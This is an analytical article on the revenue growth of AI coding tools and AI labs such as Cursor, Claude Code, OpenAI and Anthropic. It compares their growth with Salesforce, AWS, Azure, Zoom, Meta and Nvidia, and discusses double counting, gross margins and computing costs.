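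Annualized revenue = $608 million × 365 ÷ 48 = $4.6 billion

This supports the $4 billion the press reported in June and suggests that Cursor's growth had slowed sharply. Its revenue had been doubling every three or four months, but growth from $4 billion in mid-June to $4.6 billion in early September implies a doubling time of about 13 months. The June figure was a round number. If revenue was actually $3.5 billion then, the doubling time was seven months, still about twice as long as before.

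SpaceX changed Cursor's name to Grok Build on 30 November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). Later revenue figures may be harder to find, because SpaceX reports Cursor as part of a large AI division. The division's revenue rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter to $7.56 billion in the third (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Cursor accounted for $0.6 billion of that increase. Much of the division's business is renting out computing capacity.

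The figures for GitHub Copilot, Lovable and Replit are older. In July 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that Copilot was already a bigger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it in 2018. Press reports had put GitHub's revenue at the time of the purchase at $200–300 million a year, so Copilot passed that level about two years after it went on sale. Lovable, a Swedish company whose users describe an app in plain language and get a working version, launched in November 2024. It announced $100 million of ARR eight months later and $200 million in November 2025.

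Replit had run an online coding service since 2016 and was still earning less than $3 million a year when it released an agent in September 2024. A year later it reported ARR of $150 million. The company and its customers' basic needs existed long before the agent, but revenue grew quickly only once the product could build software by itself.

| Tool | First release | $1 million to $100 million | $100 million to $1 billion |
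| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cursor | 2023 | about 12 months | 10 months |
| Claude Code | February 2025 | at most 9 months for both stages together | |
| Codex | spring 2025 | at most 9 months for both stages together | |
| Lovable | November 2024 | at most 8 months | below $1 billion in November 2025 |
| Replit | 2016; agent in September 2024 | about a year, from $2.8 million to $150 million | below $1 billion in September 2025 |

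The 12-month figure for Cursor relies on a common estimate that its run rate was about $1 million at the end of 2023. The labs' tools look faster partly because Anthropic and OpenAI already had millions of users and many corporate contracts, and could offer a coding agent to customers who were paying for other products. Cursor had to find each customer itself, so its growth is better evidence of how quickly programmers will take up a new product.

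### Why programmers bought first

Of the three common explanations for this growth, the best supported is that a developer can start using a tool without anyone else's permission. Cursor sold mainly to individuals in its early days, according to Sacra. At $20–40 a month, a run rate of $100 million takes between 210,000 and 420,000 subscribers, none of whom has to go through a purchasing department. Businesses came later, and by June 2026 they provided about $2.6 billion of Cursor's $4 billion, according to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy. Claude Code followed a similar pattern. Businesses made up over half of its revenue by February 2026, and business subscriptions had quadrupled since the start of the year, according to Mentat, a site that tracks AI news.

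Many employers were deciding whether to pay for AI coding tools that their staff already used, which matters for the argument that slow companies hold AI back.

The second explanation is that programmers are technically skilled, so they can install a rough early product and put up with its faults. Claude Code began as a side project by an Anthropic engineer, Boris Cherny. In Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026), Cherny recalled that so many engineers had taken it up that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked whether they were being made to use it. But employees of an AI lab are among the most receptive test users a coding agent could have. The episode may better support a related explanation, that AI labs are full of programmers and therefore built what programmers wanted. Lovable's growth suggests that users don't need technical skill, since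 many of its customers cannot code.

The third explanation is that software can check much of a coding agent's work, while a legal brief or marketing plan has no equivalent test. A program either runs or crashes, and most serious projects come with automatic tests. An agent can use these to find its own mistakes, and a lab can use them to train and grade models. The SWE-bench Pro benchmark, for instance, grades a model's changes on software tasks by running tests. PitchBook reported scores of 69.2% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

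The evidence that this caused the early sales is indirect. Claude Code's revenue more than doubled in the weeks after agents improved in late 2025, which is consistent with that explanation, but better agents would have sold more regardless of why they improved. Tests also catch only the errors that someone thought to test for. *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) argues that checking is becoming the main bottleneck in software development, now that agents working in parallel can write more code than people can review.

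All three explanations were proposed after the growth happened, and nobody has cleanly compared programming with another profession that shares only some of these features. Programmers' high pay probably helped too. If a programmer's time costs an employer $100 an hour, a $20 monthly subscription pays for itself by saving 12 minutes a month.

### Counting the same dollar twice

Suppose a developer pays a coding tool company $200 a month. The company doesn't have its own model, so it pays a lab $160 for the tokens the developer uses.

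| | Monthly revenue | Annualized |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding tool | $200 | $2,400 |
| Lab | $160 | $1,920 |
| Sum of the two | $360 | $4,320 |
| What the developer paid | $200 | $2,400 |

Both companies can properly count the $160 the tool pays the lab as revenue, just as a bakery's sales and its miller's sales both include the cost of the flour. But adding their revenues to measure spending on AI gives $360, when the customer paid only $200. The correct total is the lab's $160 plus the $40 the tool keeps.

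The overlap was large for Cursor. Wired, as summarized by Simplify, reported that Cursor was one of OpenAI's five biggest customers, with estimated spending of over $1 billion a year. That is more than a fifth of Cursor's annualized revenue and excludes what Cursor paid Anthropic.

Because Cursor is part of SpaceX, the same dollar can also appear three times in the accounts of SpaceX and Anthropic. SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic, and Grok Build still offers Anthropic's models. When a Grok Build customer uses Claude, SpaceX records the subscription, Anthropic records the tokens, and SpaceX can get some of that money back as rent for computing capacity.

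Double counting barely affects the labs' growth. The combined $131 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic in October does not include any toolmaker's revenue. Adding all of Cursor's $4.6 billion would make the total only 3.5% too high, even if every dollar were a duplicate. Double counting is a much bigger problem for totals that cover AI start-ups, because many of them resell the labs' models.

Reports of market share can also confuse tools with models. inter.capital, an investment site, put Claude's share of companies' coding work at 42–54%, compared with about 21% for OpenAI. Those shares are for the model, whichever tool it runs in, so work done with Claude inside Cursor should count towards them. PitchBook gave the 54% as the share of Claude Code, Anthropic's own tool, which is probably too high.

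### Thin margins

In the example, the company selling the tool keeps $40 of every $200 before paying its staff, a gross margin of 20%. Established software companies often keep 70–80%, because serving one more customer costs them very little. A company selling an AI coding tool pays for more tokens whenever a customer does more work.

Cursor kept even less of its revenue than the tool in the example. Komo reports that its maker, Anysphere, reached a slight gross profit in 2026, which means that the direct costs of the service had until then equalled or exceeded its revenue. This was partly because of flat subscriptions. Cursor lost money on a customer who paid $20 and used $60 worth of tokens, and the heaviest users cost it the most. Charging for use at the labs' own prices stops such losses but leaves little profit, unless the tool gets a discount or customers leave part of their allowance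 unused.

Competition from suppliers made this worse. Anthropic was selling models to Cursor when it launched its own coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic can set any price for Claude Code because it does not have to buy Claude from another company. Sacra reports that Cursor declared a state of emergency and made training its own model a priority.

Suppose the tool in the example moves half of the developer's use to its own model or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. If serving that half costs $20 instead of $80, total model costs fall from $160 to $100 and the gross margin rises from 20% to 50%, while the lab's revenue falls by half.

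Cursor has partly done this. It trains a family of models called Composer, and Amplifying notes that SpaceX began supplying computing power for them in April 2026, before the acquisition. By July, Cursor was also offering Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI business, according to *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026). AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reported that Grok Build's terminal version runs several open-weight models as well as Anthropic's and Google's.

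Training a model good enough to replace Claude is expensive, and Cursor may not manage it. PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) argued that the $60 billion purchase depends on Cursor succeeding. It estimated that xAI, the AI developer SpaceX had already bought, was losing 44 cents per dollar of revenue before interest, tax and depreciation, and asked whether the money would be better spent on rockets and satellites.

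### Customers and suppliers who left

When Cursor switched to charging by use in June 2025, some subscribers used up their monthly allowance after a few prompts and received unexpected bills. The chief executive apologized and offered refunds for surprise charges between 16 June and 4 July. Complaints continued, but Cursor's revenue run rate doubled between June and November.

Cursor's share of the market fell 15 points between June 2025 and May 2026, to 26%, according to Digital Applied, which used data from Ramp, a company that issues corporate payment cards. Cursor's revenue grew about eightfold over the same period, but its rivals grew faster. Ramp's data covers only its own customers, many of them young technology companies, which are the buyers most likely to try something new.

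According to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, some organizations had already pulled back from Claude Code because charges mount quickly when nobody manages token use. A company that pays by use can reduce its spending the same day by setting a lower limit, whereas with a fixed price per seat it would have to take the tool away from someone.

A toolmaker can also lose its supplier. On 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop providing models to Cursor on 12 November. The company said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service, and cited broken contracts at Musk's other companies. Cursor accounted for about 2% of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI later postponed the cutoff without setting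 a new date, so the cutoff itself does not explain why OpenAI's revenue stopped growing in the autumn, though Cursor may have started moving work to other models early.

Windsurf, a smaller rival of Cursor, had a similar experience in June 2025, when Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the start-up. That deal fell through, and Cognition, another start-up, bought Windsurf in July.

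Clear falls in revenue are hard to find in this market, but private companies mostly announce revenue when it passes a milestone or when they are raising money. Other data can show what these announcements leave out. In September 2025, analysts at Barclays found that visits to Lovable's website had fallen about 40% from their peak that summer. Lovable still announced $200 million of ARR two months later, so either paying customers stayed while casual visitors left, or the remaining customers were spending more.

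## How does this compare with the fastest business software and cloud companies?

Salesforce, which sells online software for keeping track of customers, took nine years to grow from $1 billion of annual revenue to $10 billion. Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, took between three and four years, the shortest time among eight of the best-known earlier companies. OpenAI took 21 months and Anthropic took 11.

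### Lining companies up by revenue

Comparing companies at the same age can mislead. Salesforce started in 1999 and took ten years to reach $1 billion of annual revenue. OpenAI started in 2015 and reached a run rate of $1 billion in 2023, which makes it look only slightly faster. But OpenAI spent most of those eight years as a research lab with almost nothing to sell. Small companies also tend to grow faster than large ones, since a few new customers can double their revenue. It is fairer to compare how long each company took to grow from $100 million to $1 billion, and from there to $10 billion.

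Recognized revenue should also be compared with recognized revenue where possible. SaaStr (2026), a publication for software founders, wrote in April 2026 that Salesforce had taken about 20 years to reach $30 billion in annual revenue and Anthropic had taken under three. But Anthropic's $30 billion was a run rate, and the revenue it earned over 12 months did not pass $30 billion until about September. A five-month difference hardly matters next to 20 years, but it could change the result of a closer comparison. The time between two revenue milestones is less sensitive to this problem, because using run rates makes both dates earlier by a similar amount if growth is steady.

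Most companies publish annual totals, so the date on which 12-month revenue passed a mark has to be estimated. If revenue grew by a constant percentage during the year:

Fraction of the year elapsed = ln(mark ÷ earlier total) ÷ ln(later total ÷ earlier total)

Salesforce's revenue was $749 million in the fiscal year that ended in January 2008 and $1,077 million in the next. The formula gives 0.80 of a year after January 2008, so its 12-month revenue passed $1 billion around November 2008.

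The table applies this method to figures from annual reports and listing documents. ServiceNow sells software for handling companies' internal requests, Snowflake stores and analyzes business data, Slack is a workplace messaging service, and Wiz sells security for cloud systems. Amazon Web Services (AWS) is Amazon's counterpart to Azure. Wiz's entry uses ARR because the company never published accounts. OpenAI's intervals use run rates.

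| Company | Years from $100 million to $1 billion | Years from $1 billion to $10 billion | Best year's growth from a base above $1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salesforce | 4.7 | 9.0 | 37% (fiscal 2012) |
| ServiceNow | 4.4 | 8.6 | 39% (2017) |
| Snowflake | 2.7 | not reached | 69% (fiscal 2023) |
| Slack | at $0.9 billion after 4 years | | |
| Zoom | 2.8 | not reached | 55% (fiscal 2022) |
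| Wiz | at $0.5 billion after 2 years | | |
| AWS | not published | about 4.7 (start estimated) | 70% (2015) |
| Azure | not published | about 3.6 (estimated) | about 99% (fiscal 2017) |
| OpenAI | under 1 | 1.8 | about 250% (2025) |
| Anthropic | 1.0 | 0.9 | about 1,190% (12 months to September 2026) |

There is no record of Slack or Wiz growing beyond $1 billion in revenue as independent companies, because Salesforce bought Slack in 2021 and Google agreed to buy Wiz in 2025. OpenAI's 2025 growth figure is based on press reports that its revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.1 billion in 2025.

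The older companies' revenue growth slowed as they got larger. Salesforce and ServiceNow each took about twice as long to increase revenue tenfold the second time as the first, while Anthropic took slightly less time the second time.

You and Bye wrote that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by over 100% a year, and the table is consistent with this. Alex Clayton of the investment firm Meritech reached a similar view in 2025, after reviewing the growth of more than 200 software companies that had gone public. SaaStr reported that he had never seen growth like that of the AI labs. But such a review leaves out divisions of larger companies, which include two of the closest matches to the AI companies' growth.

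### Zoom, AWS and Azure

Zoom's pandemic year came closest to the AI labs' growth. Its revenue rose 326% in the fiscal year that ended in January 2021, from $623 million to $2.65 billion, as offices and schools moved to video calls. The table shows only 55% for Zoom because that year started below $1 billion. Zoom's quarterly revenue was $328 million in the quarter that ended in April 2020, a pace of $1.3 billion a year, and rose 191% to $956 million a year later. Zoom had therefore nearly tripled its revenue in a year from a pace above $1 billion before the AI labs did. Zoom doubled its revenue in its fastest quarter, while Anthropic's grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 from a base 14 times as large.

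But Zoom's revenue growth slowed to 7% in fiscal 2023 and 3% the year after. Almost everyone who needed video calls had started within a few months, and offices that already held their meetings on Zoom had little reason to buy more. Zoom's experience shows that businesses can adopt software very quickly when they have to, and that a year of very fast growth predicts little about the next. OpenAI has roughly tripled its revenue each year for nearly three years, without a lockdown forcing customers to buy.

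AWS is the stronger contender over a longer period. Amazon opened it in 2006 but didn't publish its results until 2015, so the date it reached $1 billion in revenue, probably late 2011, is an estimate. Its revenue was $1.8 billion in 2012 and $12.2 billion in 2016. Growth was 69% in 2013, fell to 49% in 2014, a year of steep price cuts, and recovered to 70% in 2015. Like the AI labs, AWS charged by use, kept cutting its prices and had to pay for large data centres before customers filled them. It is probably the best precedent for the AI labs, and it took more than twice as long as OpenAI to grow from $1 billion to $10 billion.

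Azure grew faster than AWS from the same starting point, though its early revenue has to be estimated because for years Microsoft published only Azure's growth rates. These were 113%, 99%, 91% and 72% in the fiscal years from 2016 to 2019. In July 2025 Microsoft announced Azure revenue of more than $75 billion for the year just ended. Working backwards from that figure gives about $1.5 billion in fiscal 2016 and close to $10 billion in fiscal 2019. These amounts are rough because Microsoft changed what it counted as Azure, but growth at those rates multiplies revenue by ten in under four years from almost any starting point. Azure had help from Microsoft's existing contracts with most large companies, but OpenAI still grew about twice as fast as Azure, and Anthropic about four times as fast.

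### Salesforce from $1 billion to $10 billion

Salesforce is a useful benchmark because it set the earlier records. Salesforce (2009) described itself as the first enterprise cloud computing company to reach $1 billion of revenue in a fiscal year. Salesforce (2015) claimed to have reached $5 billion faster than any other business software company, and Salesforce (2018) made the same claim about $10 billion.

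Salesforce had revenue of $1.077 billion in the year that ended in January 2009, according to eWeek's *Salesforce.com Sees Record Revenues*. That was 44% more than the year before, according to Sramana Mitra. Growth dropped to 21% in the following year, during the recession, when Salesforce reported revenue of $1.306 billion. It recovered to 37% in fiscal 2012, on revenue of $2.27 billion (Salesforce, 2012). Growth stayed above 30% for three more years and was about 25% in each of the next three, bringing revenue to $10.48 billion in the year that ended in January 2018.

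| | From about $1 billion | To about $10 billion | Time | Growth per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salesforce (fiscal years) | January 2009 | January 2018 | 9 years | 1.29 times | 33 months |
| OpenAI (run rate) | August 2023 | May 2025 | 21 months | 3.7 times | 6.3 months |
| Anthropic (12-month revenue) | May 2025 | April 2026 | 11 months | 12 times | 3.3 months |

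The recession explains little of this difference. If Salesforce had grown by 37% every year, its best rate in the period, it would still have needed more than seven years to multiply its revenue by ten. Acquisitions also inflated its growth, because it bought several large companies in those years, including the marketing software firm ExactTarget in 2013. Gross reporting explains little of Anthropic's lead. Subtracting 17% for the cloud partners' share would delay each of Anthropic's revenue milestones by about a month at the rate it was growing.

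A better objection is that $1 billion was a larger share of the software market in 2009, but the AI labs' growth is no slower when the comparison starts at $5 billion to adjust for this. The research firm Gartner put world spending on business software at a little over $200 billion in 2009 and more than $1 trillion in 2025, so a company with $5 billion of revenue in 2025 had about the same market share as Salesforce had when it reached $1 billion. OpenAI's run rate rose from $5 billion at the start of 2025 to almost $50 billion in September 2026, which again took 21 months. Anthropic's 12-month revenue rose from $4.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $35.3 billion nine months later, doubling every 3.1 months on average.

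### What held earlier companies back

Business software companies grew mostly by hiring salespeople. If each salesperson signs $1 million of new yearly contracts a year, a company needs 10,000 of them to add $10 billion of yearly revenue. It must hire them before the revenue arrives, because each may need six months to learn the product and find customers. Salesforce spent almost half of its revenue on sales and marketing in fiscal 2018. Anthropic spent 19% of its revenue on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of 2026, and most of that went to channel partners. Everything else in the category, including its own sales staff and advertising, came to no more than 3% of revenue.

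Anthropic could not have grown this way if every large customer had needed a long negotiation. By September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives the figure for a year earlier as 950. Much of the increase probably came from existing customers whose spending had passed $100,000. Sacra lists a self-service business plan that starts at 20 seats for $20 a month each, with usage charged on top. A company can start at $400 a month and be spending a hundred times that by the end of the year without signing anything new.

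Contract cycles also slowed earlier companies' sales. A company usually buys business software for one to three years, which protects the seller because a rival may have to wait until renewal to win the account. In January 2018, Salesforce had $20.4 billion of contracted revenue that it had not yet recognized, equal to 21 months of sales at that quarter's pace. Anthropic's customers can start quickly, but most can also leave quickly. At the end of September 2026, it had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue not yet recognized, equal to less than two and a half months of sales.

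Under per-seat pricing, the number of employees limits what a customer can spend. A firm paying $100 a month for each of its 1,000 salespeople spends $1.2 million a year and has no reason to pay more unless it hires or buys another product. When agents are priced by usage, spending can rise a lot without any new users. Sacra reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier.

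Usage pricing alone cannot explain how fast OpenAI and Anthropic have grown. AWS, Azure and Snowflake also charge mainly by use, but none of them grew as fast from a comparable size. Snowflake's net revenue retention was 223% in July 2019, when it was still a small private company, and 178% in January 2022. Its customers paid more as they stored more data and ran more queries, and how quickly they did so depended on the pace of their own projects.

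The more important difference may be that AI tools require less migration. Before a company can use Snowflake fully, it has to copy years of records out of an older database, check them and rewrite the reports that relied on that database. Moving to AWS often meant rebuilding software that had run for years on the company's own machines. A programmer can add Claude to an existing product by writing a short request to Anthropic's servers, without changing the rest of the system, and a coding agent works on the files a team already has. The advantage is smaller when a model has to read and change a company's internal records, because someone still has to connect it to them.

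Earlier cloud companies also built sales channels that AI companies now use. A bank that wants a new supplier typically checks its security, negotiates terms and sets up payment, which can take months. If the bank already uses AWS, it has done much of this with Amazon and can buy Claude through the same account. Many large customers have committed to spending a minimum amount with a cloud provider, and purchases through the provider often count towards it. The three companies that resell Anthropic's models this way also supply its computing, as Rijo noted. Snowflake has a $200 million partnership with Anthropic that includes selling to businesses together.

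These shops are not new, and Snowflake used them too. They help most when a product needs little installation, because buying it is then the slowest step. In return, the cloud companies keep a share of each sale.

The supply of chips limits AI companies, though it barely limited Salesforce. When demand exceeded the capacity Anthropic had reserved, the company bought more under short-term contracts. Nolan reported that these cost significantly more than its multi-year deals.

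### Do computing costs make AI revenue worth less?

Critics of these comparisons argue that a dollar of AI revenue is worth less than a dollar of software revenue. Computing costs could leave an AI lab far short of the 70–80% gross margin usual in software. If the lab pays most of its revenue to whoever owns the chips, $10 billion of revenue might produce less gross profit than $3 billion does at Salesforce.

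A year before Anthropic's filing, this was a fair description of the company. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that its cost of revenue was $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, 135% more than a year earlier. That implies a cost of about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025, on revenue of $1.16 billion:

Gross margin, first half of 2025 = (1.16 − 1.02) ÷ 1.16 = 12%

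Gross margin, first half of 2026 = (16.28 − 2.4) ÷ 16.28 = 85%

The second figure is higher than Salesforce's, which was about 74% in fiscal 2018. Before the filing, PitchBook had named gross margin as one of five areas where investors needed to know more to justify Anthropic's $965 billion valuation. The Information headlined its newsletter on the prospectus *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

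The 85% margin is flattering, though, because it leaves out two large costs. Counting the $2.7 billion of partners' fees as a direct cost instead of a sales expense would lower the margin to about 69%, close to that of ordinary software. The other omitted cost is the computing that Anthropic uses to develop new models. This is arguably part of the cost of keeping current customers, because an AI lab whose models fall behind can lose its sales within months, whereas a software company can stop adding features for a year and keep most of its customers.

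A harsher test is to subtract everything Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure, for customers and research alike. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculated that this spending fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Sacra's totals extend the series by one quarter. (Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research computing alone in the first half of 2026, but Sacra's figures put all computing in that half at $8.9 billion, so the larger number probably includes other research costs.)

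| Period | Revenue | All computing and infrastructure | Left over | Share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First nine months of 2025 | $2.5 billion | $4.4 billion | −$1.8 billion | below zero |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.3 billion | 28% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $6.0 billion | 52% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $7.1 billion | 42% |

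Salesforce's gross profit was about $7.7 billion in all of fiscal 2018, the year its revenue passed $10 billion. Anthropic had nearly that much left from a single quarter's revenue after paying for research computing, which has no equivalent in Salesforce's figure. If partners' fees were again 17% of revenue, subtracting them too would leave Anthropic about $4.2 billion, or 25% of revenue.

Anthropic's gross profit also grew faster than Salesforce's. Salesforce took a little over nine years to raise its yearly gross profit from $1 billion to $10 billion. Anthropic spent more on computing than it earned in revenue in the 12 months to March 2026, but had about $13.5 billion left after computing costs in the 12 months to September. It therefore passed both the $1 billion and $10 billion marks within six months. That interval exaggerates how fast the underlying business grew, because a figure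 that starts below zero can pass both marks quickly.

A constant lower margin reduces a company's size on this measure but not its growth rate. Suppose Anthropic always kept 25 cents of each dollar and Salesforce always kept 74. Anthropic would need three times the revenue to keep the same amount. At the pace it grew from $1 billion to $10 billion, its revenue triples in a little over five months. Adjusting for the lower margin therefore sets Anthropic back by about half a year, in a comparison where the difference is eight years.

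Operating cash flow does not depend on how a company classifies its costs, so it provides a check on the comparison. Salesforce generated $2.74 billion of operating cash flow in fiscal 2018, or 26% of revenue, up from 21% when its revenue was $1.3 billion. Anthropic generated $6.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 20% of revenue, according to Sacra. Anthropic rents most of its computing, so those payments already reduce its operating cash flow. Tully found that it spent only $482 million on equipment and other capital goods in the first half of the year.

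OpenAI has not published accounts that can be tested in the same way. SaaStr, citing confidential financial documents obtained by the Wall Street Journal, wrote in April 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were both close to an operating profit before training costs. With those costs included, OpenAI projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026. The objection may still be right for OpenAI, and Anthropic's margins are poor evidence about it because OpenAI serves hundreds of millions of people who pay nothing.

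The quality objection is stronger when it concerns how long the revenue will last. Salesforce's customers had committed to pay it for almost two years ahead. Anthropic, by contrast, has made long commitments to pay for infrastructure. Tully counted $630 billion of these agreements in the first version of the prospectus, 70% of which the company cannot cancel. Kahn reported that Anthropic has been offering businesses lower token prices in return for multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum, which would bring it closer to Salesforce's model.

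High computing costs also make profits more sensitive to price. If Anthropic had charged 20% less in the third quarter of 2026 and customers had used the same amount, the $7.1 billion left after computing costs would have fallen 48%, to $3.7 billion. The same price cut at Salesforce in fiscal 2018 would have reduced its gross profit by 27%.

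## Has any company of this size grown this fast?

Anthropic appears to have grown slightly faster at its present size than any earlier company. Between early April and the end of October 2026, its run rate rose from $30 billion to $81 billion, doubling every 4.8 months. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI models run on, grew through almost the same range in 2023, doubling every 5.6 months. OpenAI has grown more slowly than Nvidia did.

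### From $10 billion to $100 billion

Few business software companies have reached $10 billion in yearly revenue. The investor Tunguz counted 20 years for ServiceNow to get there, 19 for the security firm Palo Alto Networks and 18 for the online shop builder Shopify.

OpenAI reportedly expected its revenue to rise from $13 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2028 or 2029. In an October 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth*, Greg Burnham searched the past fifty years for American companies in any industry that had gone from $10 billion to $100 billion of yearly sales in ten years or less. He found seven, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws*. Tesla and Meta were the fastest at seven years, and Google took ten. Moderna, a vaccine maker, and Cheniere Energy, which exports natural gas, had grown quickly to $10 billion but never passed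 $40 billion.

The seven-year record depends slightly on how the two revenue marks are dated. The table uses revenue over the previous 12 months, taken from company accounts for every company except ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

| Company | Passed $10 billion | Passed $100 billion | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla | June 2017 | not by the end of 2025 | more than 8 |
| Meta | June 2014 | May 2021 | 6.9 |
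| Nvidia | February 2018 | August 2024 | 6.5 |
| Apple | January 2005 | June 2011 | 6.4 |
| ByteDance | 2019 | 2023 | about 4 |

Tesla's figure of seven years relies on rounding up its revenue, which peaked at $97.7 billion a year up to 2025. Apple's entry counts from the second time it passed $10 billion, because it first did so in the 1990s and its revenue then fell by half.

ByteDance is the most important company to add to Burnham's search, which left it out because it is not American. It publishes no accounts, but press reports put its revenue at about $7 billion in 2018, $17 billion in 2019, $34 billion in 2020 and $110–120 billion in 2023. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025) puts its growth from $1 billion to $100 billion at six years. Even if these figures are off by 10 or 20%, ByteDance clearly grew faster than any of the American companies.

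### When demand arrives all at once

Most of the growth in Nvidia's 6.5 years came near the end. Its revenue was $27 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, $61 billion in the next and $130 billion in the one after that. In late 2025 it reported $57 billion for a single quarter (Heimer, 2025). Nvidia is an awkward precedent for the AI labs because its growth comes from the same boom as theirs, with customers buying its chips to build and run AI models.

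The Covid-19 vaccine makers briefly grew even faster. Moderna's revenue rose from $0.8 billion in 2020 to $18.5 billion in 2021. Its 12-month revenue took seven or eight months to rise from $1 billion to $10 billion, compared with 11 months for Anthropic. Pfizer, already very large, increased its revenue from $42 billion in 2020 to $100 billion in 2022, helped by its Covid-19 vaccine and pill.

Moderna's revenue then fell to $6.8 billion in 2023 and $3.2 billion in 2024, and Pfizer's fell to $58.5 billion in 2023. Governments had ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew how many they would need, and most people wanted only a few injections. As with Zoom, growth during the pandemic was a poor guide to what followed, though an office that uses Claude every day has more reason to keep paying than vaccine buyers did.

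### How far the labs have to go

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has had $100 billion in revenue in a year. Anthropic's 12-month revenue passed $10 billion in April 2026 and reached $35.3 billion by the end of September.

OpenAI's 12-month revenue passed $10 billion around October 2025. Sacra puts its revenue for the first quarter of 2026 at $5.7 billion, and 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's, puts the second quarter at about $6.7 billion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) puts the third at $10 billion. Adding roughly $5 billion for the last quarter of 2025 brings the total for the 12 months through September 2026 to about $27 billion.

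A company with $100 billion in annual revenue averages $25 billion a quarter. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have to rise by 47% to reach that level, and OpenAI's would have to grow to two and a half times its size.

The labs are closer to $100 billion on run rate. Anthropic's run rate is $81 billion, so it would have to grow by less than a quarter. At its July to October pace, it would reach $100 billion in late January 2027, about a year after passing $10 billion. Recognized revenue lags run rate, so Anthropic's 12-month total would reach $100 billion around July 2027, 15 months after passing $10 billion.

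Growth could also level off. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic would bring in about $82 billion in revenue over a year if growth kept slowing as it did in the third quarter. This would happen if each quarter's growth rate were about a third of the previous quarter's, and revenue would then level off near $84 billion a year. Anthropic's run rate in October was already slightly above the $78 billion that this path implies for the fourth quarter.

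Anthropic can now easily beat the older records. It needs to grow only 7% a year from here to match ByteDance's four-year growth. OpenAI would need to grow 32% a year to match ByteDance and 14% to match Meta.

OpenAI's own plans are more ambitious. Its projection, reported in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026), requires growth of about 60% a year from the current run rate. If that growth were steady, OpenAI's 12-month revenue would pass $100 billion in the autumn of 2028, three years after it passed $10 billion. Unless Anthropic sets the record first, OpenAI could therefore set it while growing at a fraction of its past rate.

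### Inflation and a larger world economy

American prices rose by about 40% between 2014 and 2026, so Meta's $10 billion in revenue then is equivalent to about $14 billion now. The world economy grew by more, from about $80 trillion to roughly $124 trillion without adjusting for inflation. A company today needs about $15.5 billion in revenue to match the share of the world economy that Meta had.

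Measured from $15.5 billion to $155 billion, Anthropic's climb would take 17 months instead of just under 13, still far less than the almost seven years Meta took. Anthropic's run rate passed $15.5 billion in February 2026 and would pass $155 billion in July 2027 if it kept growing at its July to October pace.

The same correction makes Meta's growth look slower. The economy was growing too, so when Meta's revenue had multiplied by ten, its share of the world economy had multiplied by only about eight.

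Over a century, the method used to adjust old figures matters far more. Blockworks' *The incredible, incomprehensible, possibly impossible world of trillion-dollar tech valuations* put the value of US Steel in 1901 at about $46 billion after inflation. But US Steel was worth about 6% of a year's American output, and 6% of today's annual output is around $2 trillion. A merger created US Steel, so it isn't a precedent for growth, but it does show why a search of the last fifty years can't easily support claims about all of business history.

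### Picking winners after the fact

People choose the companies for these comparisons already knowing which ones succeeded. FutureSearch compared Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Facebook and ByteDance, which took 28, 18, 14, 11 and 6 years respectively to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion. It concluded that the time needed falls by about 40% per decade. On that trend, a company that reached $1 billion in 2023, as OpenAI did, should need four to five years, so passing $100 billion in 2027 would not be unusual.

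The trend depends on which successful companies are included. It no longer holds if the list includes Nvidia, which passed $1 billion in annual revenue in 2001 and took 23 years to reach $100 billion.

Burnham's list includes only companies that reached $100 billion, which also makes past growth look faster than it was. Several hundred American companies have more than $10 billion of yearly revenue, and most of them will never multiply it by ten. The labs' lead over a typical company of that size is larger than their lead over the companies on the list.

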